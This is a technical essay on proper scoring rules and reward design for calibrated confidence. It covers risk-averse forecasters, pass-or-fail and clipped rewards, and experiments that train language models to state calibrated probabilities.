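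Liu and Saona also ask which payment rules are proper at every positive k, so that the designer wouldn't need to know the forecaster's risk aversion. Leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, only two kinds are. Either the payments don't depend on the report, or the forecaster gets a fixed higher amount when the outcome it called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. An extremely risk-averse forecaster looks only at the worst payment each report could bring, and would choose a safer report regardless of its belief if one existed. Every report must therefore have the same worst payment, which leaves very little room for the payments to vary. So a rule that is proper at every positive k can reveal at most which side of one half the belief lies on, at least if it pays in money and not in lottery tickets.

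They also ask how to make a forecaster willing to do costly research when payments must lie between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no events, one of the best rules pays the same for every report on the same side of the forecaster's starting belief. Honest reporting is optimal under that rule, but so is any other report on the same side as the honest one. A reward that encourages a model to gather evidence may therefore do little to make its stated probabilities exact.

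### Measuring the curve in people

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, tried to measure each person's distortion and remove it. Their 21 subjects watched a series of 20 coin tosses and estimated the probability that the coin was false, meaning that it repeated its previous outcome 70% of the time. A version of the Brier reward determined their pay. Each subject then chose nine times among 21 gambles that used the same scoring formula for payoffs but had stated probabilities. If someone facing a stated probability of 80% picked the gamble that corresponds to a report of 70%, Sonnemans and Offerman took that person's report of 70% in the coin task to mean a belief of 80%.

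On average, the correction made almost no difference, with a mean report of 60.8% and a mean corrected belief of 60.3%. A correct calculation from the tosses would have given 45.9%, so the subjects' errors came almost entirely from misjudging the coins. The researchers dropped three subjects whose choices were inconsistent, which left only 18. Each made many paid judgments, and this repetition may weaken risk aversion because good and bad luck tend to even out.

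A later experiment found more distortion. In *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues asked people how likely it was that certain statements were true, such as that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. They also had 93 subjects report on events with known probabilities from 0.05 to 1. The subjects answered exactly one half 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% if they had reported honestly. Charting a person's reports against the known probabilities shows how that person responds to the score, and reading the chart backward converts the person's other reports into beliefs.

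Under a smooth concave curve, only a belief of one half leads to a report of one half, so smooth risk aversion can't explain the excess of answers at exactly that value. A curve with a corner can explain it. Suppose people care twice as much about falling below the sure payment from a report of one half as about rising above it. Then everyone with a belief between one third and two thirds does best by reporting exactly one half, and someone who believes 0.75 reports 0.60. Because so many beliefs lead to the same report, a chart can't be used to recover someone's belief from a report of one half. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker later proposed adding a fixed amount to the payment for one of the outcomes. This keeps the score proper, and if the amount is large enough, no report gives a sure payment any more.

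### When is the belief recoverable?

For a yes-or-no event, a smooth, strictly increasing curve and a smooth, strictly proper score with positive weight w, the best report reveals the belief whenever it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The expected reward has zero slope at such a report, and this condition rearranges to

q/(1 - q) = p/(1 - p) · f'(S0(p))/f'(S1(p)),

with S1 and S0 as in the equal-slope test. The right-hand side depends only on the report and the curve, so it gives a single belief. Information is lost only if different beliefs lead to the same report of 0 or 1.

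The two cases can be close, as they are when the penalty is the absolute error raised to a power m. This penalty, |p - y|^m, is the Brier penalty when m = 2, and for any m above 1 the best reported odds are the believed odds raised to the power 1/(m - 1). A forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.57 at m = 4, 0.84 at m = 1.5 and 0.9998 at m = 1.1. In principle, one can recover the belief from any of these reports. At m = 1, every belief above one half leads to a report of 1, so one can't tell a belief of 0.6 from a belief of 0.9. A real model's reports are noisy and rounded, so I would treat the belief as unrecoverable at m = 1.1 too.

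### Curved rewards in machine learning

Training code can introduce a curve directly, by squashing or exponentiating the reward, or through the objective. For example, a risk-sensitive objective may replace the average reward with -(1/k)·log of the average of e^(-k·reward), which Liu and Saona use to model a risk-averse forecaster. The outer logarithm doesn't change which report is best, so this objective distorts reports exactly as the exponential curve does. With a negative k, which favors occasional high rewards, a model trained on Brier rewards becomes overconfident.

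The focal loss, a popular alternative to the log loss for training image classifiers, is a curved log reward. Written so that higher is better, it is (1 - p)^γ·log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Setting γ to 0 gives the plain log reward, and a larger γ reduces the weight on examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that it is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. Their analysis relies on the function

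φ(p) = (1 - p)^γ - γ·p·(1 - p)^(γ - 1)·log p,

which is the slope of the focal reward with respect to the log reward. To recover the beliefs, one divides each reported probability by its φ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two classes, a report of 0.70 means a belief of about 0.82 at γ = 1 and 0.91 at γ = 2.

The slope φ rises a little above 1 at small probabilities and then falls to 0, so the curve is convex at the low end and concave elsewhere. With two classes, the best report is therefore underconfident unless the belief is one half or certain. With 1,000 classes, even the most likely class can be improbable enough that the best report is overconfident. In both cases the recovery formula applies and leaves the top-ranked class unchanged. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has no such formula because its best output depends only on which class is more likely.

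Recovery also requires the model to have learned the best report. On synthetic data with known probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the formula brought the calibration error of a small network almost to zero. On real images, it greatly improved calibration for a 110-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but worsened it for the same network trained in the standard way on CIFAR10, a smaller set of everyday objects. The formula helped less as the network grew or the training data shrank. The researchers attribute this to large networks overfitting their training labels and becoming overconfident, which offsets the underconfidence from the focal loss. Correcting only the underconfidence then leaves the networks overconfident.

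## What happens when a score is reduced to pass or fail?

Reducing a score to pass or fail hides most of the forecaster's belief, and a badly chosen pass mark also makes honest reports fail. All reports that pass under the same outcomes earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Applying a smooth curve to the score instead usually leaves each report corresponding to one belief. The harm from using a pass mark depends on what the code checks.

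### The answer, the favored side and the error

The correctness reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If a model assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward by that estimate is 0.7 points whether it states a confidence of 0.7, 0.1 or 1, so every report is optimal, including the honest one.

The zero-one score is also proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the report is on. A model trained on it can at least learn which outcome is more likely.

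A cut-off on the Brier penalty isn't proper. Suppose a forecast passes if its penalty is at most 0.04, which means the report is within 0.2 of the outcome. An honest report of 0.7 is 0.3 away if the event happens and 0.7 away if it doesn't, so it never passes. Any report from 0.8 to 1 passes whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

With a more lenient pass mark of 0.36, a report passes if it is within 0.6 of the outcome. Reports from 0.4 to 0.6 then pass whatever happens, while an honest report of 0.7 passes only 70% of the time, so the forecaster does best by hedging. Even a forecaster who is 99% sure does best by reporting a number between 0.4 and 0.6.

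The log reward and any other symmetric score behave in the same way. A pass mark on such a score requires the forecast to give some minimum probability to whatever happens. If the minimum is above one half, forecasters who are less sure than that exaggerate. If it is below one half, forecasters hedge. At exactly one half, which corresponds to a Brier penalty of 0.25, the result depends on whether a score exactly at the pass mark passes. If it fails, the pass mark reproduces the zero-one score. If it passes, a report of 0.5 can never fail, so every uncertain forecaster should give it.

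The problem again doesn't show up on easy questions, because with a pass mark of 0.04, an honest report above 0.8 or below 0.2 is at least as likely to pass as any other report.

### Numerical answers within a tolerance

Graders of numerical answers often accept anything within a fixed distance of the true value. The best answer is then the center of the interval, twice that distance wide, that is most likely to contain the value. If the model's beliefs form a symmetrical bell curve, this center is also the mean, so the model still does best by reporting its mean.

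When a model's beliefs are skewed, the answer most likely to pass can be far from the mean. Suppose a model believes that the delay to a delivery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, so that short delays are the most likely and a few are very long. If the grader allows an error of one day either way, an answer of 1 day covers delays from 0 to 2 days and passes 18% of the time, compared with 7% for an answer of 10 days. With an exponential distribution, the best answer always equals the tolerance, so a model that expected an average delay of 100 days would also answer 1 day.

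### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Accuracy, usually the main measure reported for language models, is the correctness reward averaged over a set of questions. It normally scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

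Their proof starts from the fact that some answer must be right. If the list of possible answers is finite, the model must therefore assign at least one of them a positive probability. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores 0. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday still raises its expected score by naming a date, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

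Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

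Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten evaluations that appear on popular leaderboards. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its grading instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 - t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. With a belief of q, answering earns on average

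q - (1 - q)·t/(1 - t) = (q - t)/(1 - t),

which is positive exactly when q is above t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore call for penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, gave the penalty for 75% as 2, but a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67%. An equivalent rule gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

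The threshold has to appear in the question because no single pattern of abstaining is best for every penalty. Once the model can read the threshold, the best policy for every penalty is to answer whenever its belief exceeds that threshold.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties for wrong answers would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard against them. The safeguard generates two answers, asks the model whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. The study ran four models on SimpleQA with and without it. Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised every score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by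 abstaining on every question.

The experiment is good evidence about which models a grading rule favors, but it didn't train any models on the penalties. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

### From one threshold to the Brier reward

A single threshold shows only whether the model's belief is above or below it. Suppose the code treats any stated confidence above 0.75 as an answer and any lower one as an abstention. A report of 0.76 then earns the same reward as a report of 0.99, whatever the outcome.

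Economists face the same limit when they let people choose between a bet on their own performance and a lottery with a known chance of winning. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes experiments of this kind. Choosing the bet shows only that the person thinks their chance of success is at least as high as the lottery's.

Using more thresholds narrows the range of reports that earn the same reward. Kalai and colleagues' experiment used thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which sort beliefs into four ranges. If the code added up the rewards at all four thresholds, a model that believed 80% could report anything between 75% and 90% without lowering its expected reward.

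With thresholds everywhere from 0 to 1, every misreport has a cost. Take the rule that gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and average it over all values of t. A model that reports p answers at every threshold below p and abstains at every threshold above it. Its abstentions contribute the integral of t from p to 1, which is (1 - p^2)/2. If the answer is wrong, this is the whole reward. If the answer is right, the thresholds below p contribute a further p. Doubling the totals gives

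- if the answer is right, 2p + 1 - p^2 = 2 - (1 - p)^2;
- if the answer is wrong, 1 - p^2.

These are the Brier rewards, -(1 - p)^2 and -p^2, with 2 points added for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The added points don't depend on the report, so the honest report is still the only one that maximizes the expected reward. Subtracting 1 from both rewards gives the sum of correctness and Brier rewards that Damani and colleagues use in training.

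A model that believes q but reports a higher p answers at thresholds between q and p, where it should abstain. At each such threshold t it loses t - q points on average. Over the whole interval these losses add up to (p - q)^2/2. Doubling this gives (p - q)^2, the expected loss from misreporting under the Brier reward. A model that reports a p below q loses the same amount, because it abstains at thresholds where it should answer.

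The thresholds don't need equal weights. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the version with penalties and shows that any continuous, positive weighting gives a strictly proper reward, as long as the total for a right answer stays finite. With equal weights, a right answer earns p and a wrong one earns p + log(1 - p), so a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points. With the penalties, the Brier reward requires a weight of 2(1 - t) on threshold t.

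The two rules lead to the same choice at every threshold, but their averages differ. The penalty version has higher stakes at high thresholds, so those thresholds count for more in its average.

Models usually state confidence in whole percentages. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best report is then one of the two allowed values nearest to the model's belief.

### A random pass mark

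A pass-or-fail reward can be strictly proper if the code draws a random pass mark for each forecast. The mark is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecast passes if its Brier penalty is below the mark. A penalty of 0.09 then passes 91% of the time, and a penalty of 0.49 passes 51% of the time. The chance of passing is always 1 minus the penalty, or the Brier reward plus 1, so the honest report passes most often.

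For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the chances of passing are:

| Report | Pass mark of 0.04 | Pass mark of 0.36 | Random pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 70% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, prove the general result for any bounded penalty, provided the draw does not depend on the report or the outcome and covers every possible penalty. If the draw covers only 0 to 0.36, the honest report of 0.7 passes 52.5% of the time, while a report of 1 passes 70% of the time.

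A random tolerance also fixes the grading of numerical answers. If an answer passes when its squared error is below the tolerance, and the tolerances cover every possible squared error, the best answer is the mean. If some squared errors exceed the largest tolerance, the best answer is the mean of only those values whose squared distance from it is below that tolerance.

The drawback is that the random pass-or-fail reward is noisier, with about five times the variance of the Brier reward for an honest report at a belief of 0.7. If the training code can already compute the score, there is little reason to add this noise unless a later step will apply a nonlinear function to the reward.

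### Paying people by lottery

An increasing curve can't distort a reward that takes only two values, because replacing "pass" and "fail" with two other numbers in the same order only rescales and shifts the reward. Economists use this fact to deal with risk aversion. If a forecaster can win only a fixed prize or nothing, the best strategy is to maximize the chance of winning, whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk.

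In one common version, the experimenter draws a threshold at random. A person whose report is above the threshold wins the prize if the event happens. A person whose report is at or below it wins the prize with a probability equal to the threshold. This is Kalai and colleagues' reward for abstaining, except that the threshold is random and the person earns a chance of a prize instead of points.

Accounts of the method's origin differ. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* says that Smith seems to have invented it in a 1961 paper. *Explaining the BDM* credits the first proposal to Grether's 1981 paper but traces the idea to Savage's 1954 work. Hossain and Okui trace the broader practice of paying people in lottery tickets to Roth and Malouf in 1979. In Hossain and Okui's experiment, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities when they were paid through a lottery than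 when they were paid the Brier reward directly.

That comparison shows an improvement, but not that people report honestly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested honesty directly. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red and asked them to report the chance that it was red. The students could win $8 in a lottery whose odds followed the Brier reward. The instructions told everyone that accurate reporting would maximize their chance of winning, but the groups saw different amounts of detail about the odds:

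| What participants saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than one half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People misreported most when they could see the exact chance of winning that each report would give them. Of these people, 15% were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no details. When the known probability wasn't one half, most of their false reports lay between that probability and one half. Another group started without details but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

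The payoffs may explain this. Someone who knows that the probability of red is 80% can report 70% instead. This lowers their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue sees a gain of 15 percentage points for a loss of 5, but the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. One participant explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be responsible, because the participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

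*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalyzes the original data and confirms the pull toward one half. This supports the original analysis, but the data come from the same participants.

The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimate how they ranked in a group of four. When participants weren't given details of the odds, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. The gap was 4 points, and not statistically significant, when participants were given the details.

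The original 2007 experiment paid $1 for naming the right rank. This pass-or-fail reward elicits only the rank a person thinks most likely, but Danz and colleagues point out that people understand it easily and can't hedge. Simpler methods may often be good enough. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which found that payment schemes with theoretical advantages don't always produce better data than asking people without any incentive.

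These experiments are weak evidence about how language models respond to a proper score, because a model in training doesn't study a table of payoffs. But small errors also reduce a model's reward very little, since a report 0.1 away from the belief loses only 0.01 of Brier reward on average.

### What correctness rewards do to calibration

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the correctness reward alone and with correctness plus a Brier term. One pair of copies trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Another pair trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers also tested the models on unfamiliar tasks, such as trivia for the models trained on mathematics. The table gives the ECE:

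| Test | Base model | Correctness reward | Correctness plus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, after HotpotQA training | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, after mathematics training | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the correctness reward learned to answer better but not to judge its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that always claims certainty has an ECE equal to its error rate, which here is 0.37, so the drop doesn't show better judgment. The model's mean squared error was also 0.37, as constant certainty would produce, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

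On the unfamiliar tasks, training on HotpotQA with the correctness reward raised accuracy only from 53.3% to 53.9%. This gain was too small to offset the overconfidence, so calibration became worse than the base model's.

In theory, the correctness reward doesn't favor overconfidence, because it is the same for every stated confidence. Damani and colleagues didn't ask these models to state a confidence until the final test. The near-certainty therefore either came from the base model or was a side effect of training on answers, and the reward did nothing to correct it.

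The models trained with the Brier term also had a prompt that asked them to analyze their uncertainty, but this accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Giving the same prompt to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the Brier-trained model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, the classifier did almost as well as training with the Brier term, with an ECE of 0.07. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.21 for training with the Brier term.

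*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the main comparison on three models trained on mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks, the correctness reward again left each model worse calibrated than its base version. ECE rose from 0.49 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.44 to 0.53 for a version of Llama-8B. With the Brier term, ECE was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28, respectively.

The Brier term lowered accuracy more in some of these runs than in Damani and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both training tasks. In Lee and Lee's mathematics tests, accuracy fell by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 for the Llama model.

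Lee and Lee also tested Behavioral Calibration, which bases its reward on Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, almost the same as the 0.22 and 0.16 with the Brier term. This is expected, because a spread of thresholds and the Brier reward both make the honest report the best one. On unfamiliar tasks, it did slightly worse than the Brier term for Qwen2.5-7B, with an ECE of 0.22, and much worse for Qwen3-8B, with 0.31.

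An ECE of 0.2 is still a large error. On unfamiliar questions, Damani and colleagues' Brier-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, so its confidences in them added up to more than 1.

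## What happens when a reward is clipped?

Clipping replaces any number outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. If the code clips the forecaster's report before scoring it, the honest report is still one of the best. If the code clips the score instead, the honest report is usually no longer optimal. Clipping low scores favors extreme reports, and clipping high scores favors cautious ones.

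### Clipping the report

Suppose the code changes any report below 0.001 to 0.001 and any report above 0.999 to 0.999, and then applies a strictly proper score. A forecaster who believes 0.7 still does best by reporting 0.7. For a forecaster who believes 0.9995, the best score comes from 0.999, the closest number the code allows. The code scores every report from 0.999 to 1 as 0.999, so they all tie for best, including the honest report of 0.9995. The score is still proper, but it no longer distinguishes a belief of 0.999 from one of 0.999999.

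In the slope form, a score is proper only if the weight w is the same for both outcomes. Clipping the report keeps the score proper because it sets w to zero beyond the limits for both outcomes. Clipping the score sets w to zero for one outcome but leaves it positive for the other, so the possible gain and loss from changing a report no longer balance.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) average the reward for answering or abstaining over many confidence thresholds, all between a small number ε and 1 - ε, with most of the weight near the two ends. The result is a log reward applied to a report clipped to that range. Because no threshold lies outside the range, moving a report further past either end doesn't change the reward. They also scale the reward so that a right answer earns between 0 and 1 and a wrong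 one between -1 and 0, which keeps the log reward between -1 and 1 without clipping the score.

### A floor under the Brier reward

Now suppose the code caps the Brier penalty at c, so the reward never falls below -c. Take a forecaster whose belief q is at least one half. If the honest report stays clear of the cap, it earns -q(1 - q) on average. A report of 1 earns 0 if the event happens and -c if it does not, which averages

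-(1 - q)·c.

The honest report earns more than a report of 1 only if q is below c. When q is above c, the best report is 1. No report in between does better, because the penalty for being wrong reaches the cap at √c, and beyond that the forecaster can only gain by going higher.

A cap of 0.81 looks lenient, because it affects only reports above 0.9 or below 0.1. But it changes the best report for every belief above 0.81. With a cap of 0.25, every belief above one half leads to a report of 1:

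| Belief | Honest report, cap 0.81 | Report of 1, cap 0.81 | Honest report, cap 0.25 | Report of 1, cap 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | -0.240 | -0.324 | -0.196 | -0.100 |
| 0.7 | -0.210 | -0.243 | -0.138 | -0.075 |
| 0.85 | -0.128 | -0.122 | -0.057 | -0.038 |
| 0.95 | -0.043 | -0.041 | -0.015 | -0.013 |

Any cap of 0.5 or less has the same effect as a cap of 0.25. The results are symmetric for beliefs below one half, so with a cap of 0.81, a forecaster whose belief is below 0.19 should report 0.

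With a cap of 0.81, no belief leads to a report between 0.81 and 1, and a reader who sees a report of 1 can't tell whether the belief was 0.82 or 0.99.

A cap can also keep a model that starts out overconfident from learning the honest report. Suppose a model's belief is 0.6 but all of its rollouts report 0.9 or more. Under the plain Brier reward, the lowest of those reports earns the most on average, so training lowers the model's reports toward 0.6. With the penalty capped at 0.81, a report of 0.9 earns -0.330 on average, a report of 0.95 earns -0.326 and a report of 1 earns -0.324, so training raises the reports toward 1. The honest report would earn -0.240, but the model must sample a report below about 0.89 to earn more than a report of 1 does.

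### A ceiling on the reward

Suppose a ceiling stops the Brier reward from rising above -0.01, which is what a report of 0.9 earns when the event happens. Raising the report above 0.9 then adds nothing to the reward if the event happens and lowers the reward if it doesn't. A forecaster with a belief between 0.9 and 1 therefore does best by reporting 0.9. Forecasters with beliefs from 0.1 to 0.9 still do best by reporting honestly.

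This does less damage than a floor, because the best report never jumps and stays within 0.1 of the belief. A much lower ceiling does more harm. With a ceiling of -0.36, any report between 0.4 and 0.6 earns exactly -0.36 whatever happens, and no report earns more. Every uncertain forecaster should then hedge by reporting in that range, as under the lenient pass mark of 0.36.

A floor and a ceiling on the reward can cancel each other's effects. Clipping the Brier reward to the range from -0.81 to -0.01 gives every report above 0.9 the same reward as 0.9 for both outcomes, and every report below 0.1 the same reward as 0.1. That has the same effect as clipping the report to between 0.1 and 0.9, so honesty is optimal again. The effects cancel for any symmetric score on yes-or-no events, provided the two limits are the rewards that a single report earns under the two outcomes. They don't cancel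 if the training code sets only a minimum reward.

### Floors under the log reward

The log reward needs some limit to stay finite. One option is to put a floor under the score by raising the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.001 whenever it is lower. This is the same as clipping the report to between 0.001 and 0.999, except that a correct report of 1 earns log 1, or 0, instead of log 0.999, or about -0.001.

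That small difference is enough to make some honest reports suboptimal. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 99.8% chance scores -0.0144 on average by reporting 99.8% and -0.0138 by reporting 100%. The honest report gives the unlikely outcome a probability of 0.002, which is above the floor, so clipping doesn't change its score. Reporting 100% scores better because the floor limits the penalty when the unlikely outcome happens.

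The cutoff is the belief at which the two options earn the same:

| Lowest probability counted | Lowest reward | Beliefs for which 100% is the best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | -1 | all above 50% |
| 0.1 | -2.3 | above about 76% |
| 0.01 | -4.6 | above about 97.3% |
| 0.001 | -6.9 | above about 99.73% |
| 0.000001 | -13.8 | above about 99.9997% |

When a log reward is clipped, a forecaster whose belief is above some cutoff earns more on average by claiming certainty than by reporting honestly. If the floor, the probability below which the reward stops falling, is small, the cutoff is 1 minus about 2.7 times the floor. With the reward clipped at -1, a forecaster who believes 60% earns -0.67 on average for an honest report and -0.40 for reporting 100%. Even a forecaster who believes 50% earns more by reporting 0% or 100% (-0.50) than by reporting 50% (-0.69).

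Ye and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix to *AlphaBet*, where the implemented log reward has a floor at 0.001. Suppose a belief gives one outcome a probability δ below 0.001 and the other outcome the rest. If the unlikely outcome occurs, both the honest report and a report of certainty receive the floor. If the likely outcome occurs, the honest report receives log(1 - δ) and the report of certainty receives 0. Reporting certainty therefore raises the expected reward by -(1 - δ)·log(1 - δ), which is positive. Their example covers beliefs above 99.9%, and the calculation above extends the problem down to about 99.73%. Ye and colleagues used the floored log reward only in a side experiment on normalization. Their main runs used the Brier reward, which is finite everywhere and so needs no floor.

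With many possible outcomes, even a floor of 0.001 can distort moderate beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives the favorite in a contest an 80% chance and each of 100 outsiders 0.2%. Under the floored log reward, the honest report earns -1.42 on average, while the best available report, 100% for the favorite, earns -1.38. That report does better because the floor still credits it with 0.1% on each outsider, so its scored probabilities add up to 110%. If the code rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after applying the floor, this advantage disappears, and honesty is optimal for any forecaster whose beliefs are all above the floor.

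### Clipped log rewards for language models

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The model first answered a trivia question. The training code then held that answer fixed and rewarded only the stated confidence, using a log reward clipped at 0.001 and rescaled to run from -1 to 1. A response in the wrong format received -3.

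The researchers trained one set of models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and another on QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers each. They also tested the trivia-trained models on MedQA, which contains medical exam questions, and on CommonsenseQA. The table gives the ECE and the AUROC, which measures discrimination as the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

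| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| QAMPARI | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, as expected, since training doesn't change the answers. A small classifier reading the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated on TriviaQA (ECE 0.02) but worse on MedQA (0.21). The method also reduced ECE on TriviaQA for four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, though unevenly. ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

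Tan and colleagues describe this reward as a clipped log loss, which could mean that either the report or the score is clipped. The text of *Rewarding Doubt* describes clipping the report to between 0.001 and 0.999, but the printed formula doesn't match. For a wrong answer stated with confidence p, the formula takes the logarithm of the smaller of 1 - p and 0.999. At p = 1 this is the logarithm of 0, which the limits are meant to prevent. To avoid this, the formula should use the larger of 1 - p and 0.001.

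As printed, the formula amounts to clipping the report only at the low end. Honesty would still be optimal, but any wrong answer with a confidence of 10 would earn minus infinity. The untrained model mostly gave confidences of 8 or more and got over a third of its answers wrong, so training could hardly have run with this formula, and the code presumably follows the text instead.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues note that clipping gives all confidences between 0.999 and 1 the same reward, and likewise all those between 0 and 0.001, so the model can't learn to distinguish confidences within either range. They consider the effect minor when the limit is small enough. It doesn't arise in their experiments, because a scale from 0 to 10 has only one value in each range.

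The coarse scale also means that it hardly matters whether the code clips the report or puts a floor under the score. With either method, a model should report 10 instead of 9 when its belief exceeds 97.8%, to one decimal place. The good results are therefore evidence that a log reward with a limit can train calibrated confidence, but they don't show whether a floor under the score would do harm on a finer scale.

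Clipping also affects log scores used for evaluation. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores an agent's stated chance of success at every step of a task. It clips reports to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before computing any log score, which is safer than clipping the score afterward. The penalty for a stated confidence of 1.00 on a failed task is then 13.8 points. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, it would be 6.9.

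The choice of clip can change the result a lot for overconfident models. On Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the stated confidences clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Their average log score was 5.66 points worse than a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. A failure at 0.95 loses only 3.0 points, so most of the gap must come from failures at 1.00, where the clip alone determines the penalty. After recalibration, the average was 0.008 points better than the constant forecast, while AUROC changed by only 0.01.

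A developer who wants finite penalties can also choose a score that is already bounded. Raghu and colleagues point out that the Brier reward and their Beta(2,4) reward both limit the penalty for a confident error and remain strictly proper. Bounded penalties also matter when the code adds the score to a correctness reward.

### When a small floor matters

A floor of 0.001 under the log reward is harmless in practice for most yes-or-no forecasting. Claiming certainty gains at most about 0.001 points on average over an honest report, while reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 loses about 0.15. Chance also has a much larger influence than the floor. Among 1,000 events that each have a probability of 0.2%, about two would happen on average, but none or four would not be unusual.

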